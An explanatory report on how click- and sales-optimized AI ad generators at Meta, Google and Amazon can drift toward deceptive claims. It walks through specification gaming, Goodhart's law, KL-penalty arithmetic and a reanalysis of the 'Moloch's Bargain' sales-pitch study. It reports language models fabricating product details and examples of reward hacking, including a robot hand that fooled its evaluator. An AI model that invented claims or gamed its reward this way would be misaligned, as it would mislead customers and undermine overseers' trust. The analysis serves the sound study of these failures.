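# Deceptive and exploitative content in ads optimized for clicks and sales

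## How automated systems write, choose and pay for ads

Companies such as Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Google and Amazon sell advertising space on their websites and apps. In recent years they have also begun to produce the ads. An advertiser describes a product, and a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text, writes several versions of an ad. The platform shows those versions to people and gives more space to the ones that earn the most clicks or purchases. Changing or choosing content based on measured results like these is called outcome optimization.

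Clicks and purchases don't measure honesty, so a system optimized for them may drift toward false claims, invented deadlines or the exploitation of vulnerable people even if nobody involved wants that. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides a small example of what this drift might look like. In the study, language models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, including one for a protective case for a Garmin sports watch. Neither the description nor the original model's pitch mentioned silicone. After the model was trained on the choices of simulated shoppers, its pitch promoted the case's "soft and flexible silicone material". The case may well be silicone, as many are, but nothing in the model's input supported the claim.

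### One ad, step by step

Meta's paper *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system in some detail. The system, Text Generation, is a feature of the software advertisers use to set up Facebook ads. In the paper's example, a bookstore types "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." The model returns several rewrites, which might stress a selling point or add a new message. The bookstore can accept them, edit them, ignore them or ask for more, and it can submit up to five versions for delivery. The bookstore also chooses an image, an audience, a budget and a goal.

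When someone opens Facebook, the platform runs an automatic auction to choose an ad for the open slot, which takes a fraction of a second. Software bids for each advertiser within the advertiser's budget. The platform typically weighs each bid together with a prediction of how likely the viewer is to respond, so the highest bidder does not always win. The winner usually pays per view or per click. As the bookstore wins slots, the delivery system gives more of them to whichever of its five versions perform best.

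The platform then records each showing of the ad as an impression. The click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, so 20 clicks on 1,000 impressions is a CTR of 2%. A conversion is the action the advertiser is paying to get, usually a purchase or a sign-up. Purchases often happen on the seller's own website, which reports them to the platform. The platform credits a sale to the ad if it falls within the attribution window, a set number of days after the click or view. With a seven-day window, a sale on day eight is not credited to the ad.

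Some customers whose purchases are credited to an ad would have bought anyway. Randomized experiments can distinguish those sales from the ones the ad caused. Meta used such experiments in April 2026 to estimate that a dollar of advertising brings in $4.13 of revenue on average. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, calls this method more rigorous than crediting the last ad a customer clicked. Everyday optimization, though, mostly relies on whatever signal is plentiful. Jiang and colleagues say they used CTR as a proxy for the conversion rate, the true goal, because purchases are so sparse that the conversion rate is much noisier.

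Click and sales figures don't measure whether an ad was true. If someone buys a watch case advertised as silicone and receives hard plastic, the click and the purchase still make the ad look successful unless the seller feeds returns and complaints back into the system.

### Choosing among ads and retraining the writer

The results of earlier ads can affect later ads in several ways, which differ considerably in how far they let a false claim spread.

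The simplest method is to choose among finished variants. The model that wrote the bookstore's ads doesn't change, and the platform more often shows the ads that perform better. The outcome can be no worse than the worst ad in the batch. If one of five pitches for the watch case happens to mention silicone and wins, the damage is limited to that watch case.

Retraining changes the model itself, so it affects every ad the model writes afterwards, for every advertiser who uses it. Jiang and colleagues started from past ads in which advertisers had varied only the text and kept the image, title and audience the same. They paired the versions and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (CTR) as preferred. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how well a piece of ad text will perform. Then they applied reinforcement learning (RL), in which the writing model produced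 ads, the reward model scored them, and each round of training made high-scoring text more likely. They also applied a penalty for length and another, the KL penalty, for straying statistically too far from the original model. If naming an attractive material earns clicks, retraining could lead a model that made up this detail once to do so regularly, in ads for products made of something else.

As a middle route, a system can show the model which earlier ads did well and ask for more like them, without changing the model's internal settings. The examples affect what the model writes only as long as the platform keeps supplying them.

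Researchers were using click rates to train models that write ads before the current products existed. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes numerous such studies. In one from 2020, Mishra and colleagues trained a model to rewrite weak ads into strong ones, using pairs of ads from the same group whose click rates differed by more than 10%. Most later systems first generated candidates and then adjusted the model toward the ones that users clicked. *RELATE* (2026) merges the two stages and trains the generator directly on a reward that combines creative quality, diversity and conversion rate. This brings the training signal closer to what advertisers pay for, but the rewards are rare and arrive late.

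### How far automation had gone by late 2026

In a closed loop, the measured results of earlier ads shape the next ads without a person deciding each step. All three big platforms were moving toward closed loops in 2026, from different starting points.

On June 23, Meta announced what it calls an end-to-end creative solution. The suite reports which ads are performing and why, uses that analysis to help generate new ones, and tests them. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). A feature called brand memory picks up a company's tone from its existing ads. At launch the suite was still being tested with selected advertisers, but more than 8 million advertisers use Meta's other generative tools, according to PPC Land. PPC Land also reports a change to sales campaigns, planned for the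 same summer, in which Meta's software takes a product's title, price, availability and description and assembles the best-performing ad for each viewer in real time. TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) describes the advertiser's job as shifting from making content to supplying the right context. In October, Meta gave its business assistant the ability to generate creative material, update targeting and change an ad's budget (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*).

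Google's counterpart is Asset Studio. In *Asset Studio is entering a new era of AI-powered creativity* (May 2026), Google said the tool would generate a range of ads from a marketing brief, brand guidelines, a website and a set of goals. A one-click A/B test then shows different versions to different groups of people to find which performs best. AdExchanger reported that Google told advertisers it would start automatically moving campaigns on several older settings to AI Max, its automated format for search ads, in September 2026. Campaigns with more varied, higher-quality material generally do better in the automated formats, according to another report by PPC Land (2026). This gives advertisers a reason to supply many versions, which gives the automated systems more ads to choose from.

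Amazon has one tool for making ads and another for buying ad space. Its Creative Agent researches a product and its audience, drafts storyboards and produces video and display ads, using product pages and what Amazon calls customer shopping signals. The advertiser picks from the concepts it offers. With Full-Funnel Campaigns, which Amazon unveiled on September 29, the advertiser chooses the products, creative material and budget, and Amazon's software buys the ad space, runs the campaign and keeps adjusting it toward outcomes such as customers new to the brand (Shields, 2026, *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos*). The creative material has to be approved first, and the product was open only to US advertisers at launch (Brinsa, 2026, *Amazon Becomes Seller, Planner and Grader*).

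Automated systems already chose among finished ads without a person deciding each step. A person usually still approved new ads written from the results of old ones, though Meta's per-viewer assembly leaves that person little to review because the finished ad does not exist until the viewer arrives. Most marketers also lagged behind the available tools. Nearly 60% used AI several times a week, but only 10% had fundamentally redesigned how they work, according to McKinsey's *The real signals from Cannes Lions 2026* (2026).

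### What counts as deceptive

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on deceptive business practices. Under the test in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), which the FTC (2016) later restated, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would likely affect what they do or decide.

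Under the FTC's test, a claim is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The FTC doesn't need to show intent, so the same test applies whether a seller lied, a copywriter guessed or a language model made up a missing detail. Nobody has to settle whether software can intend anything to judge whether an automated ad is deceptive.

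An unsupported claim is one that the product information given to the writer or model does not back, whether or not it is true. "Silicone" was unsupported in the Garmin pitch, but it was deceptive only if the case is made of something else and buyers care. An ad can also deceive without making an unsupported claim, for example by accurately describing a free trial but leaving out the automatic charge in the second month. Researchers often count unsupported claims because they can check them against the product description alone, whereas establishing deception requires knowing the actual product and how customers read the ad.

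Puffery is exaggeration or subjective boasting that no reasonable customer would take as fact. Advergize's *What Is Deceptive Advertising?* contrasts "The world's greatest burger" with a claim that a product is clinically proven to cut cholesterol by 15%, which someone can test. Some claims are harder to classify. Another of the trained models in the watch-case example used the phrase "high-quality materials", which El and Zou place in a gray area because it is not demonstrably false but may inflate customers' expectations.

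False urgency is pressure to buy created by an untrue signal that stock or time is running out, such as "only 2 left" when the warehouse holds 500. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. A countdown timer that restarts whenever the customer reloads the page is both false urgency and a dark pattern.

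### Four sources of bad ads

Suppose an ad describes a watch case as silicone, but the case is hard plastic. The word "silicone" could have got into the ad in four ways, which people discussing AI and advertising often fail to distinguish.

- **Selection by results.** Some versions of the ad happened to mention silicone, those versions sold better, and the system showed them more or trained on them. No one wanted a false claim.
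- **Generation errors.** Language models sometimes produce details that their input does not support, and would do so if nobody ever counted a click. Image tools have the same trouble, as when a Meta tool put a distorted bicycle into an ad for the outdoor retailer REI.
- **Instructions to sell.** Someone told the model to maximize sales, and it exaggerated in response to the instruction, with no feedback from customers at all.
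- **Dishonest sellers.** The seller knew the case was plastic and wanted the ad to claim otherwise. The software only made the lie quicker to write.

False claims in automatically written ads need different remedies depending on their source. A more accurate model would make fewer errors when generating ads, but it would not stop sellers from entering false claims. Rewriting the model's instructions would not help much if its training data still favor invented details.

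Separating the effect of selection by results from other causes requires a comparison in which only the selection varies. When a system chooses among finished ads, the winners can be compared with the whole batch. For example, a system might write five ads for each of 1,000 products, with an unsupported claim in 4% of the 5,000 ads. If such claims don't affect clicks, about 40 of the 1,000 winning ads should contain one. If 80 do, selection is favouring them. Generation errors alone cannot explain the gap, because they affect the whole batch, not only the winners. Longer or more specific ads may still be winning more often and also contain more invented details. That would count as selection by results too, but rewarding specific claims only when the product description supports them might then fix much of the problem.

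A useful test of retraining compares the same model before and after, using the same product descriptions and instructions. El and Zou's experiment does this, so neither the seller nor the prompt can explain any change. But it doesn't rule out the effect of further training itself, which can make a model less accurate whatever the reward. The cleanest design therefore adds a control model that gets an equal amount of training on randomly chosen ads. If unsupported claims rise only in the model trained on winning ads, then selecting ads that win caused the increase.

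Finding a false claim in a live ad reveals much less about how it got there, because all four routes can produce the same sentence. To identify the route, an investigator would need the seller's original input, the instructions to the model, the versions that lost, and the results for each. The platforms and advertisers who hold those records seldom publish them.

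## Why selecting on clicks or sales could favour false claims

A system that optimizes ads for clicks treats a true claim and a false one alike if they earn the same number of clicks. If the false claim earns slightly more, the system will show or write more ads like it, even though nobody asked for a false ad. AI researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming, and economists call a closely related problem Goodhart's law.

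### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

*Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI lab DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, so it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. The learning methods worked properly in both cases, but the designers had rewarded something that usually accompanies success, and the software found a way to earn the reward without doing the intended task.

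A false ad that wins clicks is a clear case of specification gaming if the seller wants honest ads. If the seller doesn't care about honesty, the system is working as intended, even though it harms customers.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart and a co-author found a seemingly quite stable relationship in Britain between the money supply and later movements in output and prices, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). The relationship broke down when the authorities tried to use it to guide policy. Goodhart concluded that such a pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) repeat this wording in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak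 and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern popularized.

Goodhart's law can apply even when the original pattern was real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that a real pattern can still depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. Among ads that people wrote without seeing click data, a high CTR may well have been a sign of a good product shown to the right person. It is a much weaker sign of that for an ad that a system found by searching for whatever raises CTR.

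### From the click to the satisfied customer

An honest seller wants satisfied customers, but the ad system usually measures purchases, a proxy for satisfied customers, or clicks, a proxy for purchases.

Clicks are a weak proxy even for purchases. *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising* (Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues, 2012) compares several proxies for purchases in dozens of experiments within online display campaigns. It concludes that optimizing on clicks "seems wrongheaded" and recommends counting visits to a well-chosen page of the seller's site instead.

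Optimizing for purchases instead of clicks would eliminate ads that attract curious people who never buy. It does much less about false product claims, because customers pay before they can inspect the product. It could even make such claims more valuable, since lying about what a product is made of is more likely to produce a sale than a teasing headline is.

A system that selects for an imperfect measure also selects for whatever makes the measure differ from the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this the most fundamental of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and notes that it happens with any inexact measure. But selecting this way doesn't necessarily make things worse, because the ads with the highest click-through rate may be a little less honest than expected from their clicks and still be better for customers than the average ad.

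Customers end up worse off if the system can increase what it measures by sacrificing something they value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this with a content feed that has four valuable attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. A balanced feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the minimum score is zero, a system that optimizes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, so the total falls to about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this kind of optimization converges, every attribute left out of the score ends at its lowest possible value.

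Ad systems leave truthfulness out of the score, but the proof assumes that cutting any omitted attribute frees up room for the measured ones. That is sometimes realistic for ads. For example, deleting "material varies by model" saves space and removes a reason to hesitate. In other cases, an accurate selling point works just as well as an invented one, so giving up accuracy gains nothing. We can't tell from the theorem how common each case is.

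### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose that 2% of the ads in a large pool are misleading, and that they earn a CTR of 3.3% while the honest ads earn 3.0%. That is three extra clicks per 1,000 impressions. After each round, the system changes how often it shows each ad according to its CTR:

new share = old share × the ad's CTR ÷ the pool's average CTR

The average CTR in the first round is 3.006%, so the misleading ads' share grows from 2% to about 2.2%. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (2015) uses the same rule to describe how gene variants spread through a population, with reproductive fitness in place of CTR.

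The ratio of misleading to honest ads starts at 2 to 98, and each round multiplies it by 3.3/3.0, or 1.1. The misleading share reaches about 5% after 10 rounds, 12% after 20, 48% after 40 and 86% after 60. Someone who checked the first ten rounds would see the share rise by only three percentage points and might reasonably ignore it.

The compounding depends on many rounds in which new ads resemble the previous winners. Choosing once among finished ads can increase the share of misleading ads much less. If a model writes five ads for each product and 2% of its ads are misleading, about 90% of the batches contain no misleading ad. Even if a misleading ad won every time one appeared, only about 10% of the winners would be misleading.

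The example also gives every honest ad the same CTR. If even 1% of the pool consisted of honest ads with a CTR of 3.5%, those would eventually replace all the others, including the misleading ads. So to win, a misleading ad needs a higher CTR than the best honest ad, not just the average one. A model that keeps writing new variants can produce such an ad by adding a false claim to the best honest ad, if the claim still brings extra clicks there.

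Luck can also distort the selection of ads. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an ad placement algorithm that displays popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. A brief burst of clicks can then turn into permanent dominance. This could entrench a true ad as easily as a false one, so it adds randomness, whereas a consistent difference in CTR favours one kind of ad.

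### What the KL penalty limits

Retraining the model that writes the ads can produce the same kind of shift. Without a penalty, the best strategy under reinforcement learning is to write only the text with the highest reward, over and over. Developers therefore usually add the KL penalty, and a number called β (beta) sets how heavily it counts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result of this training has a simple form:

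new probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

If misleading texts again start at 2% of what the model writes, their reward is 0.5 higher than that of honest texts, and β is 0.1, then the odds of a misleading text rise by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. The odds go from 2:98 to roughly 297:98, so about 75% of the model's texts are now misleading.

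Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the usual way to turn choices between pairs into scores, a reward gap of 0.5 means that the misleading text wins only 62% of comparisons. An ad with a true CTR of 3.3% would beat one with a CTR of 3.0% about that often if each got 650 impressions. With 10,000 impressions each, it would win about 89% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2. If developers label only which ad won and not by how much, collecting more impressions can turn a small difference in clicks into a large difference in reward.

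About 52 rounds of selection in the earlier example would also increase the odds by this amount. The two processes are related because Korbak and colleagues show that training with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows that Bayesian updating follows the same equation as natural selection.

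A heavier penalty, with β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, would limit the misleading share to about 5%. But it would hold back improvements in honest ads just as much, because the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities move, not on whether the text is true. Suppose 2% of the starting model's ads invent a silicone case, and another 2% mention a two-year warranty that is in the product description. If both claims earn the same extra reward, the ideal result raises their probabilities by the same factor.

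The penalty works best against strange text, such as gibberish and bizarre promises. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model is penalized for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the starting model. Plausible invented details incur little penalty because the starting model already wrote them fairly often. If the starting model were more careful, and only 0.1% of its ads were misleading, the same training would raise that share to about 13% instead of 75%.

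Gao, Schulman and Hilton note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that very small but well-targeted changes can substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget. Changing "plastic" to "silicone" in an ad leaves the rest of the text unchanged. In their experiments, the KL penalty had about the same effect on quality as stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend heavily on the training settings.

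### When the same arithmetic removes false claims

Now suppose the system counts purchases that customers keep. If 10% of the people who click go on to buy, 1,000 impressions bring 3.3 purchases for a misleading ad and 3.0 for an honest one. If customers then return 20% of the misleadingly advertised products and 5% of the honestly advertised ones, that leaves 2.64 kept purchases for the misleading ad and 2.85 for the honest one. The misleading ad's share therefore falls from 2% to below 1% after 10 rounds and to about 0.1% after 40.

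In this example, returns cancel out the extra sales from the misleading ads once their return rate reaches about 14%. Retraining works the same way. If misleading texts have a reward 0.5 lower than honest ones and β is still 0.1, the share of misleading texts drops from 2% to roughly 1 in 7,000.

Returns count against an ad only if they happen while the system is still measuring. If it measures only the first seven days and most customers send the product back in the third week, it still counts 3.3 purchases for misleading ads against 3.0 for accurate ones, and the misleading share grows. Some harm never shows up as returns. *Focus on the Long-Term*, a paper by Google researchers, found that people who see poor ads learn to ignore later ones, which hurts future sales but does not count against the ad that caused it.

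In a middle case, false claims neither raise nor lower clicks or sales. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that training leaves the relative odds of two texts unchanged when they earn the same reward. A model that invents details in 2% of its ads before training would then still do so in about 2% afterward, so optimization would neither worsen the problem nor correct it.

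### The conditions for drift

An honest seller's ads should drift toward false claims when four conditions hold together:

1. The model writes some false variants to begin with. A text with a starting probability of zero stays at zero in both calculations, however well it would have sold.
2. The false variants score better than the true ones they compete with.
3. The harm falls outside the measurement, because it comes too late, lands on someone else or never gets recorded.
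4. Nothing filters out false claims before the ads run or before their results become training data.

The first condition is easy to meet, since language models invent details anyway. The second is the most uncertain, and experiments that train models on customers' choices provide direct evidence about it. The third and fourth depend on what sellers and platforms choose to measure and check.

Companies catch failures in ad systems when revenue falls, but a false claim that sells improves the figures, so someone would have to look for the problem. This limits the optimism that can be drawn from past experience with specification gaming. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known examples were benign and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes a similar point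 about ad placement, where companies catch obviously broken systems in testing, or replace them when the results are bad, and lose only some revenue in the meantime.

### Errors in the reward model

Retraining often relies on a reward model's prediction of what people will click on. Reward-model error occurs when a text scores well only because that prediction is wrong. For example, if many of the ads used to train a reward model contained both exclamation marks and large discounts, the model might give a high score to an ad full of exclamation marks but with no discount, even though real customers would ignore it.

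Gao and colleagues measured how this develops during training. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models. At first, the large model's score rose along with the smaller model's. With further optimization, the large model's score fell while the smaller model's kept rising.

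Ordinary random error would not cause that fall. If the predicted score is the true score plus noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with equal spread, then half of any gain in the predicted score is real, so the true score keeps rising. The outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful, and proves that the pattern of extreme errors determines which applies.

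*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when extreme errors are common enough. The formula above gives a sense of why. Suppose the starting model writes a worthless text once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 2 points. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the text's odds by about 485 million, so the model ends up writing almost nothing else.

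More data reduces this kind of error, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the KL distance or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it increases the achievable improvement by at most about 40%.

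A false ad can also get a high score by exploiting people's mistakes instead of errors in the reward model. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the human evaluator think it had succeeded. The evaluator did approve, just as a customer who believes a false claim about silicone does click and buy, so a reward model that predicts this click has made no error.

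An A/B test on real people can distinguish ads that benefit only from reward-model error from ads that mislead customers. The first kind will do badly, giving the advertiser good reason to drop them, while misleading ads will do well, and the results will favour keeping them. Collecting more click data reduces reward-model error but makes deception more effective, because a model that predicts real clicks more accurately also predicts more accurately which false claims people will believe. If a false claim succeeds with simulated shoppers, the advertiser can't tell whether it exploits the model's mistakes or people's until someone tests it on real shoppers.

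## Sales pitches trained on simulated shoppers

The watch-case pitch with the made-up claim about silicone comes from an experiment that tested whether training on customers' choices makes sales copy less honest. El and Zou released the study in October 2025. It reported a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and the version listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives the same figures. El and Zou took the name Moloch from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, where it stands for races to the bottom.

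The counts behind those percentages are small. Training probably did make dishonest pitches more common, but only by about three to five per thousand, and nearly all of the extra sales seem to have come from something other than dishonesty.

### How the training worked

El and Zou used 1,024 Amazon descriptions of electronics for training and another 1,024 for testing. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, wrote the pitches. El and Zou prompted them for one paragraph that would encourage customers to buy while "staying true to the provided description". Some descriptions contained little information about the product. The one for a refurbished Samsung watch covers Amazon's inspection and refund policies but not the watch's features, so the model had only the product title to work from.

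Twenty simulated shoppers compared the models' pitches in pairs. Each shopper chose the pitch they would buy from, and the majority decided the winner. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all 20 shoppers, using short biographies of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

One training method, rejection fine-tuning, throws away the losing pitches and trains the model to write more like the winning ones. The other, text feedback, does the same but also trains the model to predict the shoppers' comments on the pitches, which might explain why a pitch won.

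The trained and untrained models then wrote pitches for the 1,024 test products. Simulated shoppers chose between the pitches, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, flagged those it classified as misrepresentation.

### How many more pitches were misleading

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, replacing the film characters with random combinations of age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home. The table shows their rates, averaged over three runs, converted to numbers of pitches.

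| Audience | Model | Training | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged pitches per 1,024, before and after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film characters | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 9.3 → 14.7 | 57% |
| Film characters | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 9.3 → 13.0 | 40% |
| Film characters | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 23.3 → 24.7 | 6% |
| Film characters | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 23.3 → 26.7 | 14% |
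| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.0% | 12.0 → 13.0 | 8% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.8% | 12.0 → 12.7 | 6% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 58.8% | 25.0 → 27.7 | 11% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Text feedback | 57.1% | 25.0 → 36.7 | 47% |

With the film characters, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after rejection fine-tuning and to 1.27% after text feedback. Llama's rose from 2.28% to 2.41% and 2.60%, respectively.

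The share of flagged pitches rose in all eight comparisons, but counts this small vary a lot between runs. The 14.0% increase in the abstract is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60% after text feedback. Llama had 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches in its three runs before training and 28, 26 and 26 after, so most of the rise comes from a single low run before training. Qwen's rise after rejection fine-tuning is more convincing, because the counts went from 11, 7 and 10 to 17, 13 and 14, and every run after training was higher than every run before. The same is true of Llama's 47% rise with the demographic audience.

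The untrained models' results also show how noisy these counts are. These models had learned from neither audience, so their rates should differ between the two experiments only by chance. Untrained Qwen averaged 9.3 flagged pitches per 1,024 in one experiment and 12.0 in the other, a 29% difference. Pooling both experiments gives a steadier estimate. After training, flagged pitches rose from 10.7 to 13.3 per 1,024 for Qwen (about 25%) and from 24.2 to 28.9 for Llama (about 20%).

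The design also limited how large the effect could be. When 1% of pitches are misleading and each pitch competes against one other, at most about 2% of the winners can be misleading. If the trained models reproduced the mix among the winners, the pooled figures would mean that flagged pitches won about 60% of their comparisons. With that advantage in every round, a misleading share of 1% would grow to about 6% after ten rounds, though one round of training isn't enough to tell whether the advantage would last. Reinforcement learning can have much larger effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found that it more than quadrupled fabrications in a persuasion game.

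Some of the rise may come from further training itself rather than the shoppers' choices, since El and Zou had no control model trained on randomly chosen pitches. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) partly tests this, using situations such as a customer asking for a refund. Training a model to favour the business raised its deception rate from 21% to 23–25%, while training it to be honest lowered the rate to 17–18%. This suggests the content of the training matters. But the experiment used only two random starting points, and an increase of two to four percentage points is weak evidence that training a model to favour the business makes it more deceptive.

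### Whether deception produced the extra sales

The abstract's 6.3% and 14.0% figures come from different training methods. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama won 56.3% of comparisons with its untrained version, 6.3 percentage points above an even split. Its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from training with text feedback, which raised Llama's win rate by 5.9 points.

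The two figures are also on different scales, since the 14.0% is a relative increase in a small number. Text feedback raised Llama's win rate by 5.9 percentage points and its rate of misrepresentation by 0.3 points. The term "sales" also overstates what the win rate measures, because every simulated shopper had to buy one of the two products. The experiment therefore can't show whether better pitches would persuade more people to buy anything at all.

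Qwen's results give little sign that more misrepresentation brings more sales. With the film characters, rejection fine-tuning raised its misrepresentation by 57%, the largest relative rise in the table, but its win rate by only 0.08 points. Text feedback raised them by 40% and 0.52 points. With the demographic audience, text feedback added 7.8 points to Qwen's win rate but less than one flagged pitch per 1,024. Across all eight comparisons, the correlation between the gain in win rate and the number of added flagged pitches is about −0.05, essentially zero. El and Zou's plot shows performance and misbehaviour rising together, but it includes only combinations in which both rose under both training methods.

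Flagged pitches are too rare to explain Llama's gains. With text feedback, Llama produced about three more of them per 1,024 pitches. If those three won every comparison instead of half, they would add less than 0.2 points to its win rate. Even if all 27 of its flagged pitches always won, they would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. If the flags are roughly accurate, a seller could discard every flagged pitch and still keep most of the benefit.

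False claims may still help sell products, despite Qwen's flat result. Misleading pitches are so rare that they could win most of their comparisons without visibly changing the overall win rate. A better test would compare misleading and accurate pitches for the same product, keeping the rest of the text the same.

In the election version of the experiment, disinformation in campaign statements rose by 22–27% with the film-character audience. In the social media version, Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's fell by 15% after rejection fine-tuning and by 29% after text feedback, even though its posts became more popular.

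### What the detector counted

The detector's prompt told GPT-4o to judge whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize conduct" likely to be an unfair or deceptive practice, not to check each claim against the product description. That wording suits advice on how to cheat customers better than a pitch that makes up a product's material, so the detector may well have missed many unsupported claims. If it did, those claims could explain more of the extra sales than the flagged pitches can. The check for social media disinformation was more literal and looked for numbers that did not appear in the source article.

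El and Zou compared the detector with human labels on 20 sales pitches. They reported that it flagged 8 of the 10 misleading pitches and none of the other 10. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.89 out of 1.

That is a reasonable result for 20 examples, but 20 is too few to measure something this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches would pass the test on 10 honest pitches about 90% of the time. It would also flag about 10 honest pitches in 1,024, roughly the total number flagged for the untrained Qwen. False alarms at a constant rate wouldn't create a difference between the trained and untrained models. But if training made the pitches more enthusiastic, and GPT-4o sometimes mistook enthusiasm for deception, the count could rise without any loss of honesty.

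El and Zou classify the silicone claim as clear misrepresentation, although the description alone can show only that it was unsupported. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated products whose true attributes are all recorded. The model sees only some of the attributes, and a correct guess about a hidden one doesn't count as fabrication.

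### How well simulated shoppers stand in for people

A revised version of El and Zou's paper adds a test with human participants. People recruited online compared pitches from the trained and untrained models for 49 products and said which would make them more likely to buy. After exclusions, the remaining 38 participants favoured the trained model in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). Simulated shoppers had favoured it 55.9% of the time.

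This is fairly good evidence that the training made pitches more appealing to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini. The reported p-value (below 0.001) understates the uncertainty, because the calculation treated all 925 choices as independent even though each participant judged about 25 products. The test also provides almost no evidence about deception, because if 2.6% of the trained model's pitches are misleading, 49 pitches would contain about one.

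El and Zou acknowledge that real buyers may also punish fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge. Real buyers also receive the product, so a false claim can lead to a return or a bad review, which can't happen with El and Zou's simulated shoppers. In Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, complaints lowered a merchant's rating and its later sales. Language models acting as merchants fabricated much less when, in addition to these penalties, a short note reminded them to watch their rating and sales.

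Other studies suggest that simulated audiences are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing users of an AI assistant. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work finding that role-playing models are more predictable and cooperative than people. Simulated shoppers with these traits might accept a claim that a wary customer would question.

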